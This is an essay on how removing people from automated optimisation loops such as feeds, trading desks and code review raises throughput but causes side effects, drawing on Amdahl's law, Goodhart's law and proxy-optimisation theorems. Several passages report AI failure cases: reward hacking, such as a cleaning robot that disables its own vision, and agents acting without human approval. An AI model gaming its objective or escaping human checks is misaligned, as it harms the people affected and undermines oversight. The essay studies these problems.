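# Taking humans out of automated optimisation systems: gains in efficiency and unintended side effects

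## What the argument claims

An optimisation loop is a cycle in which a system proposes actions, carries some of them out, measures the result and adjusts to score higher on the next pass. The quantity it measures, such as clicks, minutes watched or trading profit, is its objective. Social media feeds, online advertising and electronic markets all run on these loops. People once did most of the work in them, and many loops still depend on people for some steps, such as making content or approving decisions. A recurring argument holds that people limit a loop's performance on its objective, and that removing them improves that performance but also causes harms that the objective does not measure.

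### Two loops

In a social media feed, the cycle starts with content creation, when someone makes a video, a post or a song. Something then has to pick which items each user sees and in what order. The user watches or scrolls on, and the platform records this and uses it to make the next selection. Value extraction runs alongside these steps and turns the platform's position into money, here by selling viewers' attention to advertisers.

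Fifty years ago, television relied on people at every stage. Producers made the programmes, schedulers chose the running order, research firms surveyed households to find out who had watched, and sales staff sold the advertising slots. On today's platforms, software chooses what to show, records what users do and sells much of the advertising. The software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, called a recommender system, uses engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, shares and viewing time. Human creators still make much of the material, though programs that generate text, images and video now make some of it.

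The trading desk's cycle starts with a decision to buy or sell. Someone breaks a large order into pieces, so that it does not push the price against the desk, and finds a counterparty for each piece. Afterwards the desk compares the prices it got with the prices it hoped for and changes its method. A fund manager used to make the decision and a broker worked the order by telephone or on an exchange floor. On the other side stood a market-maker, a dealer ready both to buy and to sell, who quoted prices by judgement. The market-maker lived off the bid-ask spread, the gap between the best price that buyers offer and the best that sellers ask. (A narrow spread usually goes with high liquidity, which is how easily an asset can change hands at once without moving its price.)

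In algorithmic trading, software decides on orders and sends them; high-frequency trading is its fastest form. Capital Gains, a finance newsletter, gives the example of a person who decides to buy 10,000 shares. That decision might turn into dozens of lots of 100 or 200 shares, with most of the selling done by systems that set their own spread and size. In one sense, the whole set of transactions is more than 90 per cent automated, but a person still decided to buy the shares and engineers built the trading systems.

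### What the people in a loop do

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, defines a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision. It contrasts this with a human on the loop, who oversees the process, and with systems that run off the loop, without human involvement or oversight. A slightly stricter definition is more useful for an argument about optimisation: a human in the loop is a person whose action or approval the optimisation cycle needs before it can continue. A human on the loop watches the system and can step in, but the system runs without needing their approval. A person therefore sets the pace of the cycle when in the loop but not when on it, at least until something goes wrong.

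Crootof and colleagues call their own definition misleading, because people affect automated decisions in many ways besides taking part in an individual decision. The engineers behind the trading systems are an example. It is therefore useful to sort people by what they contribute as well as by where they stand in relation to the decision.

| Role | In the feed | At the trading desk |
|---|---|---|
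| Operator: creates, approves or executes an action | Video maker, editor, advertising buyer | Fund manager, broker, market-maker |
| Monitor: watches the running system and can intervene | Moderator, engineer on call | Risk manager |
| Source of feedback: reacts, and the reaction becomes data | Viewer | Counterparty to the trade |

When people talk about taking humans out of a feed, they nearly always mean the operators. The viewer stays, because without anyone watching there is no engagement to record and no attention to sell. A platform that generated every video by machine would still have a viewer in its loop, who could scroll away. But being able to scroll away gives the viewer little control. Vendrov and Nixon point out in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that recommender systems often let users customise them deeply, but almost nobody does because setting and managing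 the preferences takes so much effort.

Markets differ on this point. The feedback comes from a counterparty's reaction, but the counterparty can be another program, whose money is worth the same as a person's. A trading loop can therefore complete a full cycle, including feedback, without a person.

One person often fills more than one role. Floor traders, for example, also watched the market while placing orders, so a firm that automates order placement may lose that monitoring without having decided to. Operators can also keep their job but contribute little. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous systems. Such teams could win on efficiency or capability while the values in their output drift from those of people working alone, even though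 a human is formally still in the loop.

### The four premises

With the roles separated, the argument comes down to four premises about operators, and about monitors where the same people did both jobs.

1. Human steps limit the loop. At least one step that a person performs is a bottleneck, a step that limits the pace or volume of the whole process.
2. Removing those steps raises the objective.
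3. The people who performed them also did unmeasured work, meaning things beyond the task that the objective records, such as refusing an instruction or noticing an error.
4. A stronger loop without that work produces side effects: consequences that matter to someone but do not count towards the objective.

The first two claims amount to the ordinary business case for automation, and a firm could accept them without accepting the later two. According to the later two, the same change also causes harm.

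Much of premise 1 is arithmetic, since the maximum speed of the whole process can be calculated from how long each step takes. Finding the slowest step requires measurement, however, and which step is slowest can change. In February 2026 the programmer Armin Ronacher described how review becomes the bottleneck in a software project when machines write the code, because proposed changes arrive faster than people can review them. The maintainers of one project he cites kept human review and reduced the number of contributions to review by automatically closing those from anyone they did not already trust.

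Premise 2 is partly arithmetic, because removing a wait gives more cycles per hour. But a higher score also requires that the replacement does the step about as well as the person did, and that the extra volume is worth something. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on groups that mix people and machines, and includes cases where machines improved results and cases where they made them worse. Trading algorithms are better than people at finding arbitrage, the chance to profit from a difference in price, and by acting on it they remove mispricing and add liquidity. But in one cooperative group-formation game, bots trained on human behaviour adapted more slowly than people, and mixed groups did worse than either all-human or all-bot groups.

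The same review includes an odder case, online auctions, where automation has a side effect without the gain expected under premise 2. Studies find that buyers who use sniping programs, which bid at the last moment, gain a negligible amount or nothing. First-time bidders who lose to a sniper become less likely to enter another auction.

Premise 3 needs evidence about particular jobs, which is hard to find because nobody was recording the work. One place to start is the list of nine roles that Crootof and colleagues give for a person in a decision process. One of these roles, correcting errors, would show up in the score in many systems. Others probably would not, such as acting as a backstop in an emergency, giving reasons to the people affected, protecting their dignity, carrying accountability and adding friction. Crootof and colleagues also report that humans in the loop are often ineffective,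 because they approve decisions without really checking them or defer too much to the machine, and because their skills fade with disuse. Premise 3 fails where the person had already stopped really checking decisions, because little is lost by removing them.

The fourth premise is a causal claim and the hardest to establish. It depends on the objective being a proxy, a measure that only partly matches what people care about. If the match were perfect, a stronger loop would be better. But a poor proxy does damage even with people in the loop; an editor paid per click will also run bad stories. Evidence for the premise therefore has to show that removing people increased the harm. This requires comparing similar loops with and without people, and measuring something the loop's operators had no reason to measure.

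### Where the parts came from

No founding text sets out all four premises together. Different writers supplied the pieces, mostly while arguing about something else.

*Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) gives the clearest description of the human step. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was criticising a research organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, partly for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. The passage, which another user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, describes each as a sequence of instructions. Both sequences begin by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given the existing data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including A's likely intermediate outcomes and other actions that would also give high values of P,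 whereas an agent executes A. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to reject it.

The calculation is the same in both cases, but in only one does a person decide whether to act on the answer. *Tools versus agents*, a later discussion of the distinction, gives the hypothetical example of someone asking such a program to prevent human suffering. The program produces two plans: kill all humans, or cure every disease and make everyone young and immortal. Anyone who reads both will immediately reject the first. That rejection is a clear example of unmeasured work, because both plans do well on the parameter and nothing in P distinguishes them.

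Karnofsky suggested that developers could let programs that propose to collect more data skip specific steps of human review once it was clear that those steps worked as intended. In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a system administrator described this as routine practice. The administrator first writes something that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, gives it the power to act with as little human input as possible. The administrator added that learning to do this safely took long experience and many errors, and that there are still surprises. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* later predicted that agents will displace tools, partly because a human step takes time. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century full automation*, Karnofsky allowed that people might keep a small, limited set of tasks in an otherwise automated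 process, but thought that more would slow it down a lot.

A feed is hard to classify under Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents. It looks like a tool to the viewer, because it lays out options and the viewer picks. For the platform, it is an agent, because showing an item is the action and no employee approves each item before it is shown.

The worry about what such a system leaves out comes from a separate source. Vendrov and Nixon wrote for the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. They argued that the movement should treat recommender systems as an alignment problem, the problem of making a system's behaviour match what people value. The most popular systems, they wrote, optimise for metrics such as clicks, time spent and daily active users, which are easy to measure and improve but correlate only weakly with what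 users care about. A better-aligned system would help users do what they would want to do if they had more information and more time to think.

They worked on this mainly because recommender systems share technical problems with the alignment of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do most intellectual work, and researchers can test solutions on recommender systems now, with real users. To estimate the direct harm, they put use of the large platforms at about 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million person-years each year, and assumed that better aligned systems would improve that time by 1 per cent. This implies an annual loss of a million years of healthy life. Vendrov added that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. An October 2021 note on the essay conceded that the evidence for concrete harms directly attributable to recommender systems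 was "quite weak and speculative". Their case supports the idea that engagement is a proxy, but they do not claim that removing people made matters worse, and they describe thousands of engineers working to raise the metrics.

For content creation, the closest statement of the first half of the argument is a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted at length in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Video Platforms Will Make TikTok Look Tame*. Karpathy called human creators plus ranking algorithms "a very, very poor optimizer" and expected AI-generated video, tuned directly for engagement or advertising clicks, to be far more effective. He also doubted that people would like the result. He offered no measurements to support these expectations.

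The fullest statement of premise 3 concerns much larger systems. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that two influences keep economies, cultures and states fairly close to what people want. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to function, which keeps them aligned without anyone intending it. They write that the significance of this second influence is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen it absent. They add that where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow the incentives more effectively, which is close to premise 4.

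That larger thesis is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios and notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The argument about feeds and trading desks does not depend on this assumption, because firms have already automated many of the steps involved.

### Jobs, and machines with goals of their own

This argument differs from the claim that automation destroys jobs, though the two are easily confused. If every broker replaced by software found equally good work the next morning, the complaint about jobs would disappear, but premises 3 and 4 would be unaffected because those brokers would still no longer be at the desk to doubt or refuse. The narrower argument needs no view on pay or employment, whereas Kulveit and colleagues rely partly on wages. In their account, the economy serves consumers because consumers have money, which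 they have mainly because they can do useful work.

The argument also doesn't require a machine that wants anything. Karnofsky thought it was a category error to describe a tool as wanting something, and the premises hold even for a script that reorders a list. Tsvetkova and colleagues argue that even simple, unintelligent programs can produce outcomes nobody intended when they are numerous and interdependent. The programs involved in the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, were ordinary trading software.

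## How removing a human step raises output

Removing a person from an optimisation loop can raise the loop's score in three ways. Each cycle takes less time, the system can try more options, and results come back sooner, so it learns faster. These gains stop at different points. Firms also tend to gain less than calculated, because work piles up at the next step that a person still does.

### Shorter cycles

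The usual way to calculate the gain in speed is Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented in 1967 while discussing how far extra processors could speed up a computer. For a loop with one human step, it reads:

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Here h is the person's share of the original cycle time, k is how many times faster the rest of the cycle becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole cycle. The denominator is the new cycle time as a share of the old one. The person takes as long as before and everything else shrinks by a factor of k, so S can never exceed 1/h, however large k gets.

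Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies this to high-frequency trading. If a person who oversees the algorithm accounts for half of the delay in its decisions, h is 0.5 and faster software can never more than double the system's speed. Suppose each decision takes ten seconds (much slower than in real high-frequency trading), five for the software and five for a trader who checks the order. Making the software ten times faster cuts the total to 5.5 seconds, a speed-up of about 1.8. Making it a hundred times faster cuts the total to 5.05 seconds, a speed-up of only about 1.98.

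Removing the trader before the software improved would only have doubled the speed. Once the software is ten times faster, removing the trader cuts the cycle from 5.5 seconds to 0.5, which makes it eleven times as fast. The incentive to remove a person therefore grows as the rest of the system improves, even if they do the job as well as ever. Branwen concludes that it may be worth replacing the person with a program that is worse in many respects but quicker or cheaper. Here, the replacement could earn a tenth as much per trade as the trader did and the desk would still earn slightly more overall, provided there were enough trades worth making.

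An automated step is sometimes better as well as faster than the human step it replaces. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. As the programs improved, players let them choose more moves. By Branwen's account, from about 2007 players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

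Amdahl's law describes how long one cycle takes, but for some loops the number of items processed matters more. A platform that checks every advertisement by hand can hire ten times as many checkers and approve ten times as many advertisements, though each advertisement still waits as long as before. Hiring doesn't help a trading desk if the price it wants disappears within a millisecond. Hiring also depends on finding enough people, and Branwen notes that the US Air Force has struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones.

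The law also assumes a fixed amount of work. In 1988 another computer scientist, John Gustafson, pointed out that people who get more computing power tend to take on bigger problems. Something similar can happen in a loop. A person who used to approve one advertisement at a time might approve a template that generates a thousand. The human time per advertisement then falls by a factor of a thousand, but the approver no longer looks at most of the advertisements, even though they still formally approve them all.

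### More candidates

A system can also use its speed to generate more options and keep the best one. Take headlines, and suppose that the quality of each is an independent random draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Measure quality in standard deviations from the average, so that a typical headline scores 0 and about one in six scores above 1. The expected score of the best of n headlines is then

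E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a single headline scores below x. The integral runs over every possible score and weights each by the chance that one headline lands there while the other n − 1 fall below it.

| Headlines drafted | Expected score of the best | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
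| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |

The figures for 10 and 100 follow from a table in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), which gives the expected gap between the best and worst draws. The expected best is half that gap because the bell curve is symmetrical. For larger samples, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the approximation (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is within 0.01 of the exact figure for 10,000.

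Returns diminish because very good headlines are rare under this model. About one draft in 740 scores above 3, one in 32,000 above 4 and one in 3.5 million above 5, so each step up takes far more drafts than the last. Branwen mentions a similar pattern in queueing, where picking the shorter of two queues gives nearly all the benefit and a third queue adds little.

Still, a small gain can be worth having if drafts cost almost nothing. Suppose 2 per cent of readers click on the average headline, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point across headlines. The best of a writer's ten drafts would get about 2.8 per cent, and the best of a model's ten thousand about 3.9 per cent. That's roughly 40 per cent more clicks for a thousand times as many drafts. No editor would pay a writer for ten thousand drafts, but a platform with a model might well generate that many for every story.

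However, the comparison overstates the model's advantage. It assumes that the writer and the model are equally good on average. A writer whose typical headline was 2.3 standard deviations better than the model's would do as well with only ten drafts. The comparison also assumes that the drafts are independent, but a model that writes ten thousand headlines for the same story will repeat itself, and near-copies add almost nothing to the best score.

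An editor who spent five seconds on each of the ten thousand headlines would need almost fourteen hours to find the best one, so in practice a program selects it using predicted or recorded clicks. The gain shrinks if the program's score only partly tracks quality. If score and quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, the winner out of ten thousand has an expected quality of only 1.93 standard deviations above average, about what a perfect judge would get from 23 drafts. Selecting strongly on a flawed score can also do harm, which the next section covers.

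### Faster learning

Each cycle also supplies data for the next. An editor who rearranges a front page every morning, using the previous day's figures, gets 365 chances a year to correct a mistake, while a program that rearranges it every hour gets 8,760. With the program, a bad layout stays up for an hour instead of a day.

A system that chooses its own actions can also choose which data to collect. Measuring a click rate of about 2 per cent with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points takes roughly 20,000 views, so giving 10,000 headlines an equal trial would take about 200 million. A multi-armed bandit gives each option a few views, then shifts traffic towards those doing well. It uses fewer views on poor headlines and, according to Branwen, is also better at finding the best option. A system that checks results during a trial can often stop after a fraction of the sample that a fixed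 trial needs. Designs that concentrate on the options that are hardest to estimate can gain 50 per cent or more over an even split.

Requiring a person to approve each change slows all of this down, since traffic can shift only as often as the person checks. The person may also veto odd-looking options, in which case the system never tests whether they work.

Branwen argues more generally that a system able to act will do at least as well as one that only advises, because it can always choose only to advise. This holds only if the system has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and runs long enough for the gains from its experiments to outweigh the losses they cause. The supporting evidence comes from statistics and machine learning, not from businesses that removed an approver and measured the difference, so it is hard to say how large the gain would be for a working feed or trading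 desk.

Some feedback is also slow whether or not a human is involved. Clicks arrive within seconds, but a dissatisfied subscriber may take months to cancel. A system that adjusts every hour will therefore learn far more about clicks than about cancellations.

### When machines write the code

The calculations so far assume that the rest of the process can handle whatever the faster step produces. Programming is a good place to test this because AI tools have sped up coding, while people still do much of the work that follows. Programmers also leave detailed records. They save related changes as a commit, then group commits into a pull request, which they use to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main code. Eventually the team publishes a new version, called a release.

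*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The company paid for AI tools and did not limit their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study used difference-in-differences, comparing each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracting the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Comparing users with non-users would have been misleading because early adopters were already unusually productive.

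Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The main estimate of AI's contribution is smaller, at 1.46 times, because output was rising across the whole company. Developers produced about 12 per cent more when they started using the tools, and the gain grew as they used them more. The direction of the effect seems more certain than its size, because one alternative method gives an average effect of adoption of only about 14 per cent, though He and colleagues think that method understates a gain that builds up over time.

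The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Reviewers could not keep up with the extra code. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. More of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half.

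These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests had tripled. By a rough calculation, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that undo earlier ones, which is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. They note that this measure misses many defects and gives little information about how hard the code will be to maintain. They also treat their estimates as an upper bound, because the company had generous tool budgets and many new projects. The gain from adoption was about 12 per cent and not statistically significant in code repositories that predate 2022, compared with 44 per cent in newer ones.

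At this company, the human bottleneck moved from writing code to reviewing it. This was partly a matter of policy, since the company could decide which changes needed a person's approval, and it kept up mostly by letting changes skip human review. Merged pull requests would probably have risen less if a person had still had to read each one carefully.

In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) expects something similar in scientific peer review, with AI eventually both writing the papers and reviewing them. One author can now generate more plausible-looking manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. This is an opinion paper and offers no measurements.

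### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a working paper from May 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang tracked output past merged code to releases for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who were using the same tools privately. They then measured how output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

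The tools fall into three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, later agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and the most recent agents take a task and work on it alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40 per cent. Adding the agents that work alongside a developer brought the total increase to about 140 per cent, and the agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But the number of projects that developers contributed to rose by only 50 per cent, and releases by 30 per cent.

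The separate estimates for the first two generations show the gain fading along the way:

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The headline comparison of 180 per cent with 30 per cent is slightly unfair, because the release figure leaves out agents that work alone, which can't publish a release themselves. Excluding them from both figures gives 140 per cent against 30 per cent, which is still a large gap. Some of the increase in commits may also reflect busy periods in which developers happen to try new tools. As a check, Demirer and colleagues looked at people who adopted Docker, a programming tool without AI, and found a lasting increase of 23 per cent, which is too small to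 explain the 109 per cent for agents.

They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How far a gain carries forward depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra code can make up for scarce human effort. At zero, it can't do so at all. They estimate the elasticity at 0.25, so a large increase in code helps only a little if nobody has more time to review and release it.

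With its fitted values, Demirer and colleagues' formula predicts that releases would rise by only about 9 per cent if the supply of code became unlimited and human effort stayed the same at all five later stages. It predicts almost the same increase for the 228 per cent more code that came with autocomplete. The model is highly simplified, as they acknowledge, and has just two fitted values, but it has the same structure as Amdahl's law. They cite a related result by the economist Charles Jones, in which fully automating tasks that make up a share s of spending raises output by a factor of at most 1/(1 − s). If people do the remaining tasks, this is Amdahl's 1/h, with h measured as a share of spending instead of time.

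Agents that work alongside developers did better than this model predicts for a tool that only writes code, probably because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests. The bottleneck is therefore moving later in the process as the tools improve.

An earlier generation of tools showed a similar gap. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States but had raised developers' online code contributions by only 3.6 per cent.

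Even a released product may not reach anyone. New iPhone apps ran at roughly 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and reached about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or people have limited time to find and try them. Limited time would be a problem for feeds too, because a platform that automated every other step would still be competing for limited hours of viewing.

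The two coding studies differ on why the gains grow over time. He and colleagues link them to accumulated use, though they can't separate this from improvements in the models. Demirer and colleagues attribute them more to better models. Among people who adopted the coding agent Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain levelled off, then rose sharply when its developer, Anthropic, released a stronger model, Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the period, showed no such rise. If better models do explain more of the growth, the main human limit is more likely to be the review, testing and release work that follows coding than developers' skill with the tools.

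People still do some of that work because AI does it badly, Demirer told Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article from the MIT Sloan business school. Demirer suggests smaller teams, with more people moved to merging, releasing and maintaining software. When review became the bottleneck at the company that He and colleagues studied, the company mostly automated that step too, rather than moving more people to it.

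## How removing a human step causes side effects

At the software company that He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of pull requests had no human reviewer by the end. The number of merged changes rose, but that number would not show whether the changes no person had reviewed were leaking customers' data. Removing a person can cause harm that the measure misses in four ways: the system optimises a flawed measure more strongly, nobody does the work that the measure left out, errors spread further before anyone stops them, or many copies of one rule make the same mistake at the same moment.

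*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains side effects with a robot that has to move a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could damage many other things in the room, and nobody can list them all. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no value, so the system may cause major disruption there for even a tiny gain on its task. Amodei and colleagues expect such disruption to be bad on average, because people's surroundings already partly reflect what they want.

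Amodei and colleagues treat reward hacking as a separate problem from side effects. In reward hacking, a system finds an easy way to score without doing the job, such as a cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it finds no mess. The two problems can overlap in a feed, where a misleading headline that gets clicks without informing anyone is reward hacking, and the misinformed reader is a side effect. Amodei and colleagues also expect more harm from systems that control things directly than from those that only make recommendations to people, because people may not be able to correct what a system does directly.

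### Stronger selection on a proxy

The previous section treated a headline's quality as a single number. Suppose instead that each headline has a quality q and a sensationalism s, both independent draws from the standard bell curve. Readers click on both, but sensationalism leaves them worse off:

clicks = q + s

reader welfare = q − c·s

Here c is the harm done by one unit of sensationalism relative to the good done by one unit of quality. A program drafts n headlines and publishes the one with the most clicks. Let m be the best-of-n value from the previous section's table. The click score, q + s, has a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's expected score is m√2. Quality and sensationalism count equally towards clicks, so each contributes half of that on average, or m/√2. Expected welfare is therefore (1 − c)m/√2.

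The table uses c = 1.5. Its last two columns add an editor who rejects any headline with s above 1. The program then publishes the most-clicked remaining headline.

| Headlines drafted | Clicks, no editor | Welfare, no editor | Clicks, with editor | Welfare, with editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.5 | −0.9 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | −1.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | −1.4 | 4.2 | 2.4 |

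Without the editor, every increase in drafts brings more clicks and leaves readers worse off, but the effect on readers depends entirely on c. At c = 0.5 the same selection raises welfare from about 0.5 to 1.4, and at c = 1 it leaves welfare unchanged. A claim that a stronger feed harms its users is therefore also a claim about the size of c, which can't be determined from click data.

With the editor, sensationalism can never reduce the value to the reader by more than 1.5, however large n grows. Quality has no such cap, so more drafts now help. The editor also needs to read only a few of the ten thousand drafts. If a program ranks them by predicted clicks and the editor reads from the top, they would typically reject fifteen to twenty before accepting one, which takes under two minutes at five seconds a draft.

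However, an editor who does this job well looks worse on the click figures as the number of drafts grows. An editor shown only the top-ranked headline would reject it a little over half the time when it came from ten drafts, and about 99 per cent of the time when it came from ten thousand. The clicks lost to the editor nearly double over the same range. All this assumes that the editor can judge sensationalism accurately and doesn't care about clicks, which isn't true of some editors.

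Selecting more strongly on many measures helps readers at first and harms them later, but in this model more selection either always helps or always hurts. The model can show the reversal if a little sensationalism does almost no harm but a lot does a great deal, for example if welfare is q − 0.4s². Average welfare is then −0.4 for a headline picked at random, about 0.35 for the best of ten, about −0.03 for the best of a thousand and about −0.46 for the best of ten thousand, which is slightly worse than picking at random.

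### Goodhart's law

Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 observation that a statistical pattern tends to break down when someone tries to use it for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later split the law into four variants, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises.

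Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal match imperfectly. A coach who picks basketball players on height alone will get players who are worse than their height suggests. In the headline model with c = 0, sensationalism is harmless noise and the winner's quality is only half its click score, but readers still gain. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest variant to deal with, because a statistician can discount the score in advance.

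Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate. Strong selection pushes the system outside the range in which anyone checked the proxy, and the relationship between the proxy and the goal may be quite different there, as in the version with s².

In causal Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal only because a third factor causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a program that scores written answers. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the program may learn to favour length. Choosing answers by their scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

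In adversarial Goodhart, someone manipulates the proxy, as when writers learn which words attract clicks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* says its experiments were unlikely to capture this variant because the models were too weak to attempt it, and warns against extrapolating from its results for that reason.

The bell curve is also a fairly favourable case. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a measure equal to the goal plus an error. If the error follows a bell curve, selecting on the measure produces only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the highest scores come mostly from extreme errors, and among them a higher score goes with a worse result. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that for general-purpose AI nobody can know beforehand how common extreme errors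 will be, or therefore when further optimisation will become harmful. It concludes that developers need to fix a limit on optimisation in advance.

### What happens to whatever the measure omits

In the headline model, the side effect was there from the start because readers click on sensational headlines. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that harm can arise even if nothing harmful raises the system's score. The paper describes the world as a list of attributes and assumes that people want more of each. Resources are finite, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum value. The score counts only some of the attributes, and the system raises that score as far as it can.

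The paper's first result is that if the system settles at a final state, every attribute left out of its score is at its lowest possible value there. For example, if a feed is scored on watch time but not on diversity, and its content is still more diverse than the minimum, the system can give up a little diversity, use the freed space to raise watch time, and score higher. The feed therefore reaches its highest possible score only when diversity is at its minimum.

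"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard to measure, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the system's score. Suppose that these two start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the attributes in its score, all four reach 5 and the total peaks at 20. The system continues because its score is then only 10 and can still rise. It ends with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of 14.1.

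Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is the stronger result that, under two conditions, total value eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the score includes. An omitted attribute must be able to sink low enough, and trade-offs must get steadily worse, so that moving too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Roughly speaking, diminishing returns satisfy the second condition.

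Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* finds these conditions both too weak and too strong. They are too weak because maximising the proxy can still leave people better off if the omitted attribute has a high floor. In Neth's example with two attributes, maximising one of them brings total value to about 4.25, which is a gain from a starting value of 4 but a loss from 6. The conditions are too strong because they exclude any scale of value with a lowest possible score, although harm can occur on such a scale. Neth's simpler replacement assumes that some omitted attribute is above its floor today, and that any world with it at its floor would be worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. This assumption is more plausible for an existing newspaper or community, but like the original theorem, it doesn't establish how long the decline takes.

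Adding the missing attributes to the score might not solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant system that counts both meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, the system can still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The paper proves that such harmful weightings exist in many settings, but acknowledges that this doesn't make them likely.

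Continued human correction changes the result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let a person check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the system a new score or switch it off. With no further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, since it might severely damage an attribute the score omits for a tiny gain. But if the system never wastes resources, and the person always chooses a score that covers the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resource, small steps are sure to improve things until the attributes matter about equally. In the example, a person who checked when all four attributes stood at 5 would switch the system off.

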